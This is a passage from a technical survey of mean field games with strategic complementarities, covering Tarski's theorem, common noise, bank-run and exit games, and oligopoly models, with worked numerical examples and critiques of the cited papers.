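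When two distributions are not ordered, submodularity does not determine the sign of the integral. For example, let states be nonnegative and let the cost be $-x^2$ times the population's mean, which is submodular. The integral then equals minus the change in the mean times the change in the average of $x^2$. If half of the population is at 0 and half at 2, and everyone then moves to 1.2, the mean rises by 0.2 and the average of $x^2$ falls by 0.56, so the integral is $+0.112$. *Submodular Mean Field Games* accordingly calls submodularity only roughly an opposite of the Lasry–Lions condition.

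In the steering example, the integral for the final cost is $-2$ times the change in the target times the change in the mean. This is at most zero under the original rule and at least zero under the reversed rule. The reversed game therefore satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition, but it still has no equilibrium, since the condition allows at most one equilibrium but does not guarantee one. Existence in the reversed game depends on whether the target varies continuously with the mean. If the target instead falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the mean rises from $-0.1$ to 0.1, there is exactly one equilibrium from $x_0 = -1$, with mean 0 and target $1/2$.

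If we smooth the original rule in the same way, the equilibria at $-1/3$ and $1/3$ remain and a third appears at 0, so the jump did not cause the multiplicity. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) makes the same point about a related game whose rule jumps when the population mean crosses zero. Two of that game's equilibria exist because of the direction in which the rule depends on the mean, not because of the jump.

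### The framework of 2022

The proof for diffusions uses little about diffusions beyond the maximum and the minimum of two trajectories. Dianetti and colleagues therefore start from a complete lattice of population paths, a set of strategies, and a map $p$ from each strategy to the path it produces. They assume that any two strategies $\nu$ and $\nu'$ can be combined into an upper strategy $\nu \vee \nu'$ and a lower strategy $\nu \wedge \nu'$. The upper one must produce a path at least as high as the supremum of $p(\nu)$ and $p(\nu')$, and the lower one a path at most as high as their infimum. For $m \leq m'$, costs must satisfy

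$$J(\nu \vee \nu', m') - J(\nu',m') \leq J(\nu \vee \nu', m) - J(\nu',m) \leq J(\nu,m) - J(\nu \wedge \nu', m).$$

Under the left inequality, a higher population makes moving up more attractive. The right inequality is submodularity in the player's own strategy. The strategies need not form a lattice. In each application, the main task is to construct the two combined strategies.

In games with *singular controls*, players can change their state in lumps, as a firm does when it buys capacity. A player's control is her cumulative purchases, which can only rise. Suppose that without purchases her stock would grow by a random factor $\mathcal{E}_t$ up to date $t$. Then

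$$X_t = \mathcal{E}_t\,(x_0 + \zeta_t),$$

where $\zeta_t$ adds up her purchases, each divided by the growth factor at the date of purchase. The larger of two nondecreasing totals is again nondecreasing, so it corresponds to a feasible plan, and so does the smaller. Together the two new plans buy exactly as much at each date as the two old ones, so the costs of purchases balance. If the other costs are strictly convex in the state, the equilibria form a complete lattice. For general drifts and nonconvex costs, the paper approximates lumps by fast continuous purchases and obtains a least and a greatest equilibrium.

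*On Mean-field Singular Stochastic Control Problems* (2026) applies the order argument to a game in which players control a Brownian motion in this way. The game has a unique equilibrium, described by a moving boundary. It is determined by an equation for the boundary and the requirement that the conjectured mean match the actual mean. The iteration that solves for both converges because the response map is increasing.

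Another application keeps the state between 0 and $M$ by pushing it back whenever it reaches an end, as in models of queues with many strategic servers. It needs no moment bound, because every distribution lies between the point masses at 0 and $M$. When a player switches from one trajectory to the other, she also takes over that trajectory's pushes at the ends.

The result for finite chains in discrete time is narrower. A player's action may depend on the date but not on her current state. For any sequence of plans, the infimum plan must have the lowest cost and the supremum plan the highest, or the other way round. The paper's example has two states and only a final cost, $\phi(i)\,\psi(s)$, where $i$ is the player's state, $s$ is the population share in state 2, and $\phi(2) < \phi(1)$. The function $\psi$ is nondecreasing and may jump. Suppose there is one period, an action $\gamma$ between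 0 and 1 leads to state 2 with probability $0.8\gamma$, and $\psi$ jumps from $-1$ to 1 at $s = 1/2$. If $s < 1/2$, state 2 has the higher cost and players choose $\gamma = 0$. If $s \geq 1/2$, it has the lower cost and they choose $\gamma = 1$. The equilibrium shares are therefore 0 and 0.8. The theorem for the discounted game allows much richer behaviour, because actions respond to the player's state and costs arise in every period.

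The framework also covers games in which players choose when to stop.

### Common noise

Common noise adds a term $\sigma^\circ dB_t$ to the state equation, where $B$ is the same for every player, so the population's distribution remains random. An equilibrium is then a random path of distributions, called *strong* if it depends only on the common noise and *weak* if it may also depend on other randomness.

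Suppose a common shock in the steering example moves every player's starting point to $-1.5$ or $-0.5$ before anyone acts. There are then two equilibria after each shock, with end points $-1/2$ and $1/6$ if players start at $-1.5$, and $-1/6$ and $1/2$ if they start at $-0.5$. Choosing one equilibrium for each shock gives four strong equilibria. The least has the lower end point after both shocks, and the greatest has the higher one. If players also observe a coin toss that has no effect on costs and use it to choose between the targets, the equilibrium is weak but not strong.

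General existence theorems give weak equilibria, and before the work on submodular games, proofs of strong equilibria mostly relied on conditions that imply uniqueness. Tarski's theorem does not require such conditions. The unknown is now a random path that depends only on $B$, and one random path is higher than another if it is higher in almost every outcome. Since a higher conjecture raises the optimal trajectory in almost every outcome, it also raises the distribution given $B$.

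*Submodular Mean Field Games* carries this out for games in which players care only about the population's mean given $B$. To get a complete lattice, it bounds the mean by an expression that includes each player's own starting point and shocks. This is a slip, because the mean can exceed this bound. If players start at 0 or 2 with equal probability, the initial mean is 1, but the bound is 0 for those who start at 0. Averaging the bound over the individual randomness repairs the argument. The 2022 framework covers the game of capacity purchases with common noise, where players may care about the whole distribution.

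*Strong Solutions to Submodular Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (Dianetti, 2022) allows several state variables and a volatility that depends on the state. Joint distributions of several variables need not have a supremum, so the proof applies Tarski's theorem to random processes instead. Two processes always have a supremum, which is the maximum taken separately for each variable and each outcome.

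The earlier pair $f_1$ and $f_2$ shows that two distributions alone do not determine an upper bound, but random variables with those distributions do. Let a coin toss give the state $(1,1)$ for heads and $(0,0)$ for tails, which has distribution $f_1$. Let a second variable, with distribution $f_2$, be $(1,0)$ for heads and $(0,1)$ for tails. Their maximum is $(1,1)$ for heads and $(0,1)$ for tails, which has distribution $u_2$. If the second variable swaps heads and tails, the maximum has distribution $u_1$ instead.

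The response map takes a process to its distributions given $B$ and then to the optimal trajectory against them. Dianetti gives two sets of conditions under which this map is monotone:

- Each state variable has its own control, drift and volatility, none of which depends on the population or on the other state variables. The costs $f$ and $g$ are submodular in the state variables and satisfy the earlier condition on states and distributions. They may be convex.
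- The drift is linear in the state and the control and may rise with the population. The marginal cost of a higher state must not increase when the state, the control or the population rises, so costs are concave in the state. The cost must also be submodular in the controls.

The theorem allows some jumps in costs as the distribution changes, but it assumes that costs are lower semicontinuous in the state and the distribution together. The steering example violates this assumption because a player at 0 has a cost of 1 when the population's mean is exactly 0, but no cost when the mean is slightly negative. Given the earlier argument about jumps, the assumption seems stronger than necessary for an equilibrium to exist.

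If costs and their derivatives are continuous, both direct iteration and fictitious play from the bottom converge to the least equilibrium, even when other equilibria exist. Fictitious play averages past responses with equal weight, so an initial conjecture that was far too low still has weight $1/n$ after $n$ rounds.

*Mean-field games with rough common noise* (2026) reaches strong equilibria by the opposite route. It assumes a strict form of the Lasry–Lions condition and dynamics that do not depend on the population, and proves that every weak equilibrium is strong, even when best responses are not unique.

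*Minimal solutions of master equations for extended mean field games* (2023) extends the order argument of the 2022 framework to the *master equation* for a class of games without common noise. A solution of this equation gives a player's value as a function of the date, her state and the current population distribution. Monotone iteration gives the least and the greatest equilibrium from every starting distribution, and the corresponding values solve the master equation in a weak sense. If the two values always coincide, the equation has only one such solution.

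## Deciding when to leave: bank runs and other exit games

In some games each player decides only when to leave, as when a depositor withdraws her savings or a firm quits a market. The 2022 framework covers such games, but Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2016), in *Mean Field Games of Timing and Models for Bank Runs*, had already applied Tarski's theorem to them.

### A bank with two dates

Suppose that depositors can withdraw at date 1 or date 2. Those who withdraw at date 1 get their deposit of 1 back. Thirty per cent of depositors have to withdraw then because they need the money, and the others can wait. If more than 40 per cent withdraw at date 1, the bank fails and those who waited get nothing. Otherwise they get 1.1 at date 2.

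Let $s$ be the share that leaves at date 1. For a depositor who is free to choose, waiting gains 0.1 if $s \leq 0.4$ and loses 1 if $s > 0.4$. The response map is therefore

$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } s \leq 0.4,\\ 1 & \text{if } s > 0.4. \end{cases}$$

There are two equilibria. In one, only the 30 per cent leave, and the bank survives. In the other, everyone leaves.

In games of timing, later exit times rank higher. One distribution of exit times ranks above another if, at every date, the share of players who have already left is no larger under the first than under the second. The run is therefore the least equilibrium and the calm outcome is the greatest.

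Letting depositors randomise adds no equilibrium between the two, because no value of $s$ leaves a depositor indifferent. As in the two-state game with a jump in payoffs, Kakutani's theorem does not apply, because the graph of the response map is not closed.

### The bank in continuous time

In the model of Carmona and colleagues, the bank's assets have a fluctuating market value $B_t$, but a quick sale would raise only $L(B_t)$. Deposits total 1 and earn more than the risk-free rate. The bank pays departing depositors from a credit line with limit $L(B_t)$ and fails once withdrawals exceed this limit. A depositor who leaves at time $t$ gets her full deposit if the remaining credit covers it, and otherwise gets whatever is left. By waiting, she earns extra interest but risks the credit running out before she withdraws.

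Depositors may observe $B_t$ exactly, or each may see only a private signal, $B_t$ plus her own noise. In the second case, they may or may not also see how many others have withdrawn. Each depositor then chooses a *stopping time*, a rule for when to withdraw that uses only the information she has so far. For example, she can withdraw when her signal falls below some level, but not the day before, because she can't yet know that it will fall.

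If all depositors observe $B_t$, it is an equilibrium for them all to run as soon as $L(B_t)$ falls to 1. The bank can then only just pay everyone, although its assets may still be worth much more than its deposits. Carmona and colleagues state that this is the only equilibrium but omit the proof, and their payoffs allow another. Suppose the assets are always worth at least 1, and $L(B_t)$ falls below 1 at some point but never below 0.6. If all the others wait until the final date, a depositor can get her full deposit at any time, so she should also wait and collect the interest. The game then has a good and a bad equilibrium, as in the classic bank-run models of John Bryant and of Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig.

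### The complementarity condition

In the general game, a player who leaves at time $t$ gets $F(W^0, W^1, \mu, t)$, where $W^0$ is the common noise, $W^1$ is her own noise, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the others' exit times. A *strong equilibrium* is a stopping time that is optimal against $\mu$ when $\mu$ is its own distribution given $W^0$. The share of players $\mu[0,t]$ that has left by time $t$ may therefore be random, but it can depend only on the common noise up to $t$.

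Let $\tilde\mu$ be a later distribution than $\mu$, meaning that $\tilde\mu[0,t] \leq \mu[0,t]$ at every $t$. Let $M_t$ be the payoff from leaving at time $t$ against $\tilde\mu$ minus the payoff from leaving then against $\mu$. The order condition requires $M$ to be a *submartingale*, a process whose expected future value, given current information, is never below its present value. A player who leaves later must therefore gain at least as much, in expectation, from others leaving later. In the two-date bank, $M$ is 0 at date 1. At date 2, it is 1.1 if the depositor is free to wait and the bank survives under $\tilde\mu$ but not under $\mu$, and 0 otherwise. The condition holds because $M$ never decreases.

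The continuous-time bank does not satisfy the condition. Suppose that the credit limit is always 0.4. If half of the depositors leave before time 1 and nobody leaves between times 1 and 2, a depositor gets nothing at either time, so waiting from 1 to 2 costs her nothing. If that half leaves between times 1 and 2 instead, she gets paid at time 1 but not at time 2. Waiting therefore costs her more in the second case, even though the others leave later. Carmona and colleagues prove more generally that if the payoff depends only on the share that has left so far, and does so smoothly, the condition holds only if the payoff is constant. The two-date bank avoids the problem because its depositors decide only once.

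The condition does hold if the damage accumulates. Suppose depositors who stay bear a cost per unit of time equal to the share that has left. Waiting from time 1 to time 2 then costs $\int_1^2 \mu[0,s]\,ds$, which never rises when others leave later. The preprint generalises this to payoffs that depend on a weighted count of exits, $\int \varphi(t-s)\,\mu(ds)$, with $\varphi$ convex, but its conditions contain a sign error. If $\varphi$ is nondecreasing, later exits lower the count, but the proof assumes they raise it. For such $\varphi$ the payoff should fall as the count rises, as one would expect in a bank.

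### Tarski's theorem for stopping times

The existence proof applies Tarski's theorem to stopping times instead of distributions. One stopping time is higher than another if it is later in almost every outcome.

The stopping times that use a player's information form a complete lattice. The later of two stopping times is again a stopping time, because the player can wait until both have occurred. Any set of stopping times has a countable subset with the same supremum, up to outcomes of probability zero. Infima also require the information to be right-continuous, which means that a player already knows at time $t$ whatever she would learn immediately afterwards.

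Fix $\mu$ and take two stopping times. In each outcome, taking the later and the earlier of the two at most swaps them, so the expected payoffs satisfy the supermodularity inequality with equality. The submartingale condition gives increasing differences in the exit time and $\mu$. If the payoff is upper semicontinuous in $t$ and integrable, a latest optimal stopping time exists, and by Topkis's theorem it rises with $\mu$.

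A later stopping time also produces a later distribution given $W^0$. The map from a stopping time to its distribution, and then to the latest best response, is therefore monotone. A fixed point of this map is a strong equilibrium. The proof does not require continuity in $\mu$, so it covers the jump at 40 per cent.

Upper semicontinuity does matter in the bank-run model. When Carmona and colleagues pass to a continuum of depositors, they count those who leave at time $t$ as already gone. A depositor may then want to leave just before a crowd does, in which case no exit time is best. Counting only those who left before $t$ removes this problem.

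The preprint constructs the earliest and latest equilibria by iteration, so its existence proof needs payoffs that are jointly continuous in $\mu$ and $t$. Tarski's theorem removes the need for this assumption, by the same argument that gave the greatest and least equilibria of the large one-period games.

The proof also allows private information. Suppose the two-date bank can survive losing 40 per cent of its depositors after a good shock but only 20 per cent after a bad one, and the two shocks are equally likely. Before date 1, each depositor who is free to wait gets her own signal of the shock, which is correct with probability 0.95. If these depositors leave only after a bad signal, the share that leaves is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.335$ when the shock is good and 0.965 when it is bad, so the bank survives only the good shock. Waiting is then worth $0.95 \times 1.1 = 1.045$ after a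 good signal, which is more than 1, and 0.055 after a bad one. Following the signal is therefore a strong equilibrium, and so is a run by everyone.

If signals are correct only 90 per cent of the time, waiting after a good signal is worth at most 0.99, so the run is the only equilibrium.

### What common noise does to compactness

Without common noise, the unknown is a single distribution of exit times, and the set of distributions on a closed interval is compact. Common noise makes the unknown a family of distributions, one for each outcome of the noise, and limits of such families can lack properties that an existence proof needs.

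Suppose everyone in the original two-date bank observes a number $Z$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, that has no effect on the bank. For each $n$ there is a strong equilibrium in which everyone leaves if the $n$th binary digit of $Z$ is 1, and only the 30 per cent leave otherwise. As $n$ grows, the joint distribution of $Z$ and the run approaches one in which a coin toss independent of $Z$ decides whether there is a run. This limit is a weak equilibrium but not a strong one, because the observed noise no longer determines whether there is a run.

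The order argument does not involve such limits. An increasing sequence of stopping times converges in every outcome, and its limit is a stopping time based on the same information.

Carmona and colleagues use a compactness argument to prove that weak equilibria exist without assuming complementarity. But the payoff must be continuous in $\mu$ and $t$, and every player must have full information. An earlier version of the preprint extended the result to partial information, but the proof had a flaw. The continuity condition also rules out the bank-run model, because the share $\mu[0,t]$ jumps when many depositors leave at once. One would have to smooth this share before applying the result.

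In *Existence of Strong Randomized Equilibria in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, Ferrari and Pajola (2025) obtain an equilibrium stronger than a weak one without assuming complementarity. They assume that the common noise has only countably many outcomes, such as the possible results of an announcement, which rules out Brownian noise. A conjecture is then a list of distributions, one for each outcome, and the set of such lists is compact.

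A second difficulty is that a player's best exit time can jump. It is the time at which a certain nondecreasing process first exceeds 0. If this process starts at $1/n$, she leaves immediately, however large $n$ is, but if it starts at 0 and stays there for a while, she waits. Adding a small upward slope to the process makes the exit time continuous. Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinitely many dimensions, then gives an equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

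As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the exit times may not converge to a stopping time. Ferrari and Pajola therefore let players randomise, which makes the set of strategies compact. They also assume that payoffs depend continuously on the conjecture through a process with continuous paths. The limit is a *strong randomized equilibrium*, in which individual exit times are random but the population's distribution depends only on the common noise.

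For example, suppose that sellers can sell at date 1 for $1-s$, where $s$ is the share that sells then, or at date 2 for a price of 0.4 or 0.7, which public news has already revealed. Early sales by others make early selling less attractive, so the order argument does not apply. There is no equilibrium in which all sellers make the same choice. But sellers are indifferent between the two dates if each sells at date 1 with probability 0.6 after the news of 0.4 and with probability 0.3 after the news of 0.7. The share that sells at date 1 then depends only on the news.

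### Paying players to stay

Ferrari and Pajola apply Tarski's theorem to games with complementarities and allow any common noise, including Brownian noise. Players get a running reward while they stay and a terminal reward when they leave. The running reward must not fall when others leave later, and the discounted terminal reward must satisfy the submartingale condition.

Their new result compares two such games. If the first has a running reward at least as high as the second's, and its discounted terminal reward minus the second's is a submartingale, then players leave later in the first game against every conjecture. Its earliest and latest equilibria are therefore at least as late as the second's, for the same reason that the extreme equilibria of the discounted game rise with a parameter.

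In the original two-date bank, suppose the government guarantees depositors who wait a payment of $x$ if the bank fails. This raises the payoff from waiting and leaves the payoff at date 1 unchanged, so neither extreme equilibrium can become earlier. If $x = 0.5$, both equilibria remain. If $x = 1.02$, waiting is better whatever the others do, and the run disappears. The guarantee then costs nothing, because only 30 per cent leave and the bank survives.

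### Monotonicity from reflected equations

To show that best responses are monotone, one can also compare the value of the game with the payoff from leaving now. *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* does this for games without common noise. Let $\xi_t$ be the payoff from leaving at time $t$, $f_t$ the running reward, and $Y_t$ the highest expected payoff from $t$ onwards. In discrete time,

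$$Y_t = \max\big\{\xi_t,\; f_t + E[Y_{t+1} \mid \text{information at } t]\big\}.$$

The continuous-time counterpart is a *reflected backward stochastic differential equation*:

$$Y_t = \xi_T + \int_t^T f_s\,ds + A_T - A_t - \int_t^T Z_s\,dW_s, \qquad Y_t \geq \xi_t, \qquad \int_0^T (Y_t-\xi_t)\,dA_t = 0.$$

The equation is backward because it starts from the known value at $T$. The term with $Z$ accounts for news that arrives after $t$, so that $Y_t$ depends only on what the player knows at $t$. The nondecreasing process $A$ raises $Y$ just enough to keep it from falling below $\xi$, and the last condition allows $A$ to increase only when $Y$ equals $\xi$.

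In discrete time, the push is what a player loses by staying too long. If leaving is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.9, then $Y_t = 1$ and the push is 0.1. If both are worth 1, there is no push and she may leave or stay. The earliest optimal exit time is therefore the first time that $Y_t = \xi_t$, and the latest is when $A$ starts to grow. The paper proves that a randomised strategy is optimal exactly when all its exits occur while $Y_t = \xi_t$ and $A_t = 0$, and presents this criterion as new even for a single player.

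Suppose others stay longer and this raises the running reward. Then $Y$ rises too, by a comparison theorem for reflected equations. If $\xi$ does not depend on the others, the gap $Y-\xi$ also rises, so it reaches zero later and the earliest optimal exit time is later. This argument replaces Topkis's theorem. If $\xi$ does depend on the others, it may rise by more than $Y$, so the paper assumes that the gap does not fall. The method therefore still requires a form of complementarity, but as a condition on the solution instead of the payoffs.

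For the latest exit time, the paper compares the pushes in $A$. This comparison requires that the other players affect neither a player's state nor her payoff from leaving. When the submartingale condition holds, Topkis's theorem applies without this restriction.

Two algorithms follow. The first starts with everyone leaving immediately, then repeatedly solves the reflected equation and has each player leave at the earliest optimal time. The exit times increase and converge to the minimal solution. The second starts with everyone staying until $T$ and uses the latest optimal times, which decrease to the maximal solution.

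For example, suppose that members of an online forum can stay until time 2 and get a running reward of $m_t - t$, where $m_t$ is the share of members still present. Leaving gives a reward of 0. If everyone else leaves at time $\tau$, a member gains from staying while $t < \tau$ and $t < 1$, so her best response is to leave at the smaller of $\tau$ and 1. Every exit time from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. The first algorithm stays at 0, and the second moves from 2 to 1 in one round. The equilibria form a complete lattice, in line with the paper's theorem for games with unique best responses.

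Comparing the value with the payoff from leaving also works in some games that violate the submartingale condition. In a bank-run model by Marcel Nutz, leaving at time $t$ pays $\exp\big(\int_0^t (r - \gamma_s)\,ds\big)$, where $\gamma_s$ is a perceived failure rate that rises with the share of players who have left. Carmona and colleagues remark that the submartingale condition appears to fail in most models of this kind. However, the ratio of the value at $t$ to the payoff from leaving at $t$ is the highest expected value of $\exp\big(\int_t^\tau (r-\gamma_s)\,ds\big)$ over exit times $\tau \ge t$, which never falls when others stay longer. If players observe the failure rate and the horizon is finite, the earliest optimal exit time is the first time this ratio equals 1. That exit time is therefore monotone in how long others stay, so Tarski's theorem applies.

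### Entropy and several equilibria

*Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* makes best responses unique by rewarding randomisation. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a player has left by time $t$, given the noise so far. The paper adds $\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(p_t)$ to the running reward, where $\lambda$ is the *temperature* and $\mathcal{E}$ is strictly concave, for example $\mathcal{E}(p) = -p\log p$. For continuous payoffs, the paper proves by Kakutani's theorem that an equilibrium exists at every temperature. As the temperature falls to zero, the equilibria converge, at least along a subsequence, to an equilibrium of the original game.

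A unique best response does not imply a unique equilibrium. The forum satisfies the paper's supermodularity condition, because the running reward rises with the number of members still present. With the entropy term, the best response is

$$p_t = \min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(-1-\frac{m_t-t}{\lambda}\right)\right\}.$$

In equilibrium $m_t = 1-p_t$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, almost everyone is present at first, but from time 0.1 an empty forum is also consistent with this equation. The solution with most members present exists until about time 0.77, when their share has fallen to 0.9. The forum can therefore empty at any time between 0.1 and 0.77. For small $\lambda$, this range runs from $\lambda$ to $1+\lambda\log\lambda$, and it approaches the original range from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls.

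Letting the temperature go to zero therefore does not select one of the forum's equilibria. An algorithm's starting point determines which one it reaches. At $\lambda = 0.1$, repeated best responses starting from an empty forum converge to the equilibrium in which the forum empties at time 0.1.

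## Firms whose goods are complements, and firms that compete

Whether the order argument applies to an industry depends on how one firm's growth affects the others. If firms sell complementary goods, such as cameras and lenses, more production by the others raises demand for a firm's good and gives the firm a reason to expand. If they sell substitutes, more production by the others lowers the price of the firm's good and weakens its reason to expand. The response map may then fall as the conjecture rises, in which case Tarski's theorem no longer applies.

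### Prices that rise with other firms' production

Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria in Mean-Field Game Models for Large Oligopolies with Strategic Complementarities*, study an industry with complementary goods up to a final date $T$. A firm's production follows

$$dX_t = b(X_t,\alpha_t)\,dt + \sigma(X_t)\,dW_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is its investment. The firm sells at the price $P(X_t,m_t;\xi)$, where $m_t$ is average production in the industry and $\xi \geq 0$ is the strength of the interaction. It maximises

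$$E\left[\int_0^T e^{-\rho t}\big(X_t P(X_t,m_t;\xi) - c(\alpha_t)\big)\,dt + e^{-\rho T}X_T P(X_T,m_T;\xi)\right]$$

with a convex investment cost $c$. The paper's examples use a linear price and a power price:

$$P = D + \xi m - x \qquad \text{and} \qquad P = D\,(\gamma m)^{\xi}\,x^{-\zeta}, \quad 0 < \zeta < 1.$$

Under both, a firm's own production lowers its price. Other firms' production raises that price if $\xi$ is positive and has no effect if $\xi = 0$.

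The order condition requires that a firm's marginal revenue not fall when $m$ rises. Both prices satisfy it for $\xi \geq 0$. The paper also assumes that revenue is concave in production, which helps to make the best investment plan unique. Comparing the maxima and minima of trajectories, as in the steering games, then shows that a higher path $m$ leads to higher production in every outcome. Volatility may depend on the state here, and the argument still works because two trajectories have the same volatility when they meet.

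Firms care only about average production $m$, so the unknown is a path of numbers instead of distributions. Investment cannot exceed a limit $\bar a$, so this path lies between the path without investment and the path with maximal investment. The measurable paths between these two form a complete lattice, and by Tarski's theorem the equilibria also form one. With the power price, revenue rises with $m$, so firms earn at least as much in the greatest equilibrium as in the least.

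For the extreme equilibria to rise with $\xi$, marginal revenue must also not fall when $\xi$ rises. This holds for the linear price whenever average production is nonnegative, but for the power price only where $\gamma m \geq 1$, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller.

With the linear price, the average price in equilibrium is $D + (\xi-1)m$, so it rises with production only if $\xi$ is above 1. If $\xi$ is below 1, the fall in a firm's price from its own production outweighs any rise from the other firms' production.

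### How the number of equilibria depends on the strength

A one-period version with the power price shows why several equilibria can exist at intermediate strengths. Suppose that each firm produces between 1 and 4 units at a cost of $x^2/2$, and let $D = 1$, $\gamma = 1.2$ and $\zeta = 0.5$. Setting marginal revenue equal to marginal cost gives

$$x = \left[\tfrac12\,(1.2\,m)^{\xi}\right]^{2/3},$$

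or the nearest limit if this lies outside the range. It is an equilibrium for everyone to produce 1 unit if $\tfrac12 \cdot 1.2^{\xi} \leq 1$, that is, if $\xi$ is at most about 3.80. It is an equilibrium for everyone to produce 4 units if $\tfrac12 \cdot 4.8^{\xi} \geq 8$, that is, if $\xi$ is at least about 1.77. Between these strengths both equilibria exist, with a third between them. At $\xi = 3$ the third has a production of about 1.10, and iterating the response map leads away from it.

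As $\xi$ rises, the greatest equilibrium jumps from 1 to 4 units at 1.77, below which full production does not pay even if all other firms produce 4. The least equilibrium makes the same jump at 3.80, above which expansion pays even if the others produce only 1.

The low equilibrium disappears only because $\gamma m$ exceeds 1 even at the lowest production. If firms could produce as little as 0.8 units, $\gamma m$ would be 0.96 at that level, and a low equilibrium at 0.8 would exist for every $\xi$. With the linear price and production between 0 and 4, the response is $(D + \xi m)/3$ until it reaches 4. The response starts above zero and stays flat after reaching 4, so it crosses the diagonal once, giving only one equilibrium however strong the interaction is.

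### The numerical study

Dianetti and colleagues computed equilibria for two dynamic versions with the power price. In the mean-reverting version, production returns towards a normal level if firms do not invest. In the decaying version, it shrinks towards zero. The respective drifts are

$$b(x,a) = a - \delta x \log x \qquad \text{and} \qquad b(x,a) = a - \delta x,$$

and the volatility is $\sigma x$ in both versions. Here $m_t$ is the geometric mean of production, $\exp(E[\log X_t])$. All firms start with a production of 1, and the investment cost is $\alpha^2/2$.

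| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Interaction strength $\xi$ | 3.8 |
| Price parameters $D$, $\gamma$, $\zeta$ | 1, 1.2, 0.5 |
| Rate of reversion or decay $\delta$ | 3 |
| Volatility $\sigma$ | 1 |
| Highest investment $\bar a$ | 12 |
| Discount rate $\rho$ | 0.02 |
| Final date $T$ and time step | 1 and 0.1 |
| Production grid | 501 points from $e^{-15}$ to $e^{15}$ |

They iterated the response map from many constant paths. In both versions, the iteration converged to a high equilibrium if the initial path was above some threshold and to a low equilibrium otherwise. In the high equilibrium, firms invest more and production grows. In the low equilibrium of the decaying version, investment falls to zero and production is close to zero by the final date. The threshold suggests that there is a third equilibrium, like the one at 1.10 in the one-period version, which iteration would miss.

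When they varied $\xi$, they found one equilibrium at low strengths, two on an interval that includes 3.8, and one again at high strengths. The interval was considerably wider in the decaying version. They attribute the single equilibrium at high strengths to the steepness of the response map. The one-period version suggests another explanation, which also explains the difference in width. In the mean-reverting version, the geometric mean without investment never falls below $e^{-1/6} \approx 0.846$, so $\gamma m$ is always above 1.01. A stronger interaction therefore raises marginal revenue whatever firms expect, and a strong enough interaction eliminates the low equilibrium. In the decaying version, the geometric mean without investment is $e^{-3.5t}$, and $\gamma m$ drops below 1 at about $t = 0.05$. After that, a stronger interaction lowers marginal revenue along that path, which helps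 to sustain the low equilibrium. For the same reason, the theorem on $\xi$ covers the mean-reverting version but not the decaying one.

### Applying a decreasing map twice

A negative $\xi$ describes substitutes. Suppose that the response map $\Phi$ is decreasing, so that $f \leq f'$ implies $\Phi(f) \geq \Phi(f')$. If $f \leq f'$ are both equilibria, then

$$f' = \Phi(f') \leq \Phi(f) = f,$$

so they are equal. Two different equilibria can therefore never be ranked. If the unknown is a single number, there is at most one equilibrium, but two distributions can both be equilibria if neither dominates the other.

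Order alone gives bounds on the equilibria but does not guarantee that one exists. Applying a decreasing map twice preserves the order, so by Tarski's theorem $\Phi^2$ has a least fixed point $u$ and a greatest fixed point $v$. The point $\Phi(v)$ is also a fixed point of $\Phi^2$, so $u \leq \Phi(v)$, and applying $\Phi$ gives $\Phi(u) \geq v$. Since $\Phi(u)$ is a fixed point of $\Phi^2$ too, it equals $v$, and therefore $\Phi$ swaps $u$ and $v$. Every equilibrium is a fixed point of $\Phi^2$ and lies between $u$ and $v$. If $u = v$, this point is the only equilibrium. Otherwise $u$ and $v$ form a two-cycle, in which each is the response to the other.

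In the game with competing workshops, where current equipment earns $3-2f$, the two-cycle consists of 0.2 and 0.7, and there is no equilibrium.

Now let maintenance costs differ, spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ centred on 0.945. Maintenance is worth $0.45\,(3-2f)$, which equals 0.945 at $f = 0.45$. The response is therefore

$$\Phi(f) = 0.2 + 0.5\left(0.5 + \frac{0.9\,(0.45-f)}{w}\right),$$

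where the large bracket is the share of workshops that carry out maintenance, kept between 0 and 1. There is an equilibrium at 0.45 for every $w$. If $w = 0.3$, the two-cycle between 0.2 and 0.7 still exists beside it, and iteration from 0 ends up in the cycle. If $w = 0.9$, iteration from 0 gives 0.675, 0.338, 0.506 and so on. These values are alternately above and below the equilibrium, and their distance from it halves each time.

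### Why competing firms can have only one equilibrium

In a dynamic industry, a rise in the population distribution $s$ affects Light and Weintraub's one-period map in two opposite ways. Firms invest less, but more of them also start the period in high states, so the map need not be monotone at all. The uniqueness proof therefore fixes the conjecture $s$ in the firms' decisions and follows their states to an invariant distribution. Let $Q(x,s,\cdot)$ be the distribution of a firm's next state under its optimal strategy. The conditions are:

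- There is exactly one optimal strategy against each $s$.
- For each fixed $s$, the process has exactly one invariant distribution and converges to it from every start.
- $Q$ rises with the firm's own state $x$ and falls when $s$ rises.
- One can rank any two population distributions. The ranking respects stochastic dominance, and distributions of equal rank give the same payoffs and transitions.

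In the applications, the ranking uses a number $H(s)$, such as average capacity, through which the population affects each firm.

Suppose $s$ and $s'$ are both equilibria and $H(s') \geq H(s)$. Start two populations from the same distribution, one playing optimally against $s$ and the other against $s'$. After one period the second population is lower, because its members expect stronger rivals. It stays lower in every later period, because a lower state today leads to a lower state tomorrow. The first population converges to $s$ and the second to $s'$, so $s$ dominates $s'$ and $H(s) \geq H(s')$. Therefore $H(s) = H(s')$, so firms face the same problem in both equilibria and use the same strategy. That strategy has only one invariant distribution, so $s = s'$.

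If the ranking is incomplete, the same argument shows only that no equilibrium ranks strictly above another. For example, if payoffs depend on one average and transitions on a second, two equilibria may exist, but neither can be higher in both averages.

Light and Weintraub apply the theorem to firms that invest in capacity or quality. In the quality model, a firm's payoff is

$$\pi(x,a,s) = \frac{\tilde c\,(x+1)^{\theta}}{\int (y+1)^{\theta}\,s(dy)} - d\,a, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1,$$

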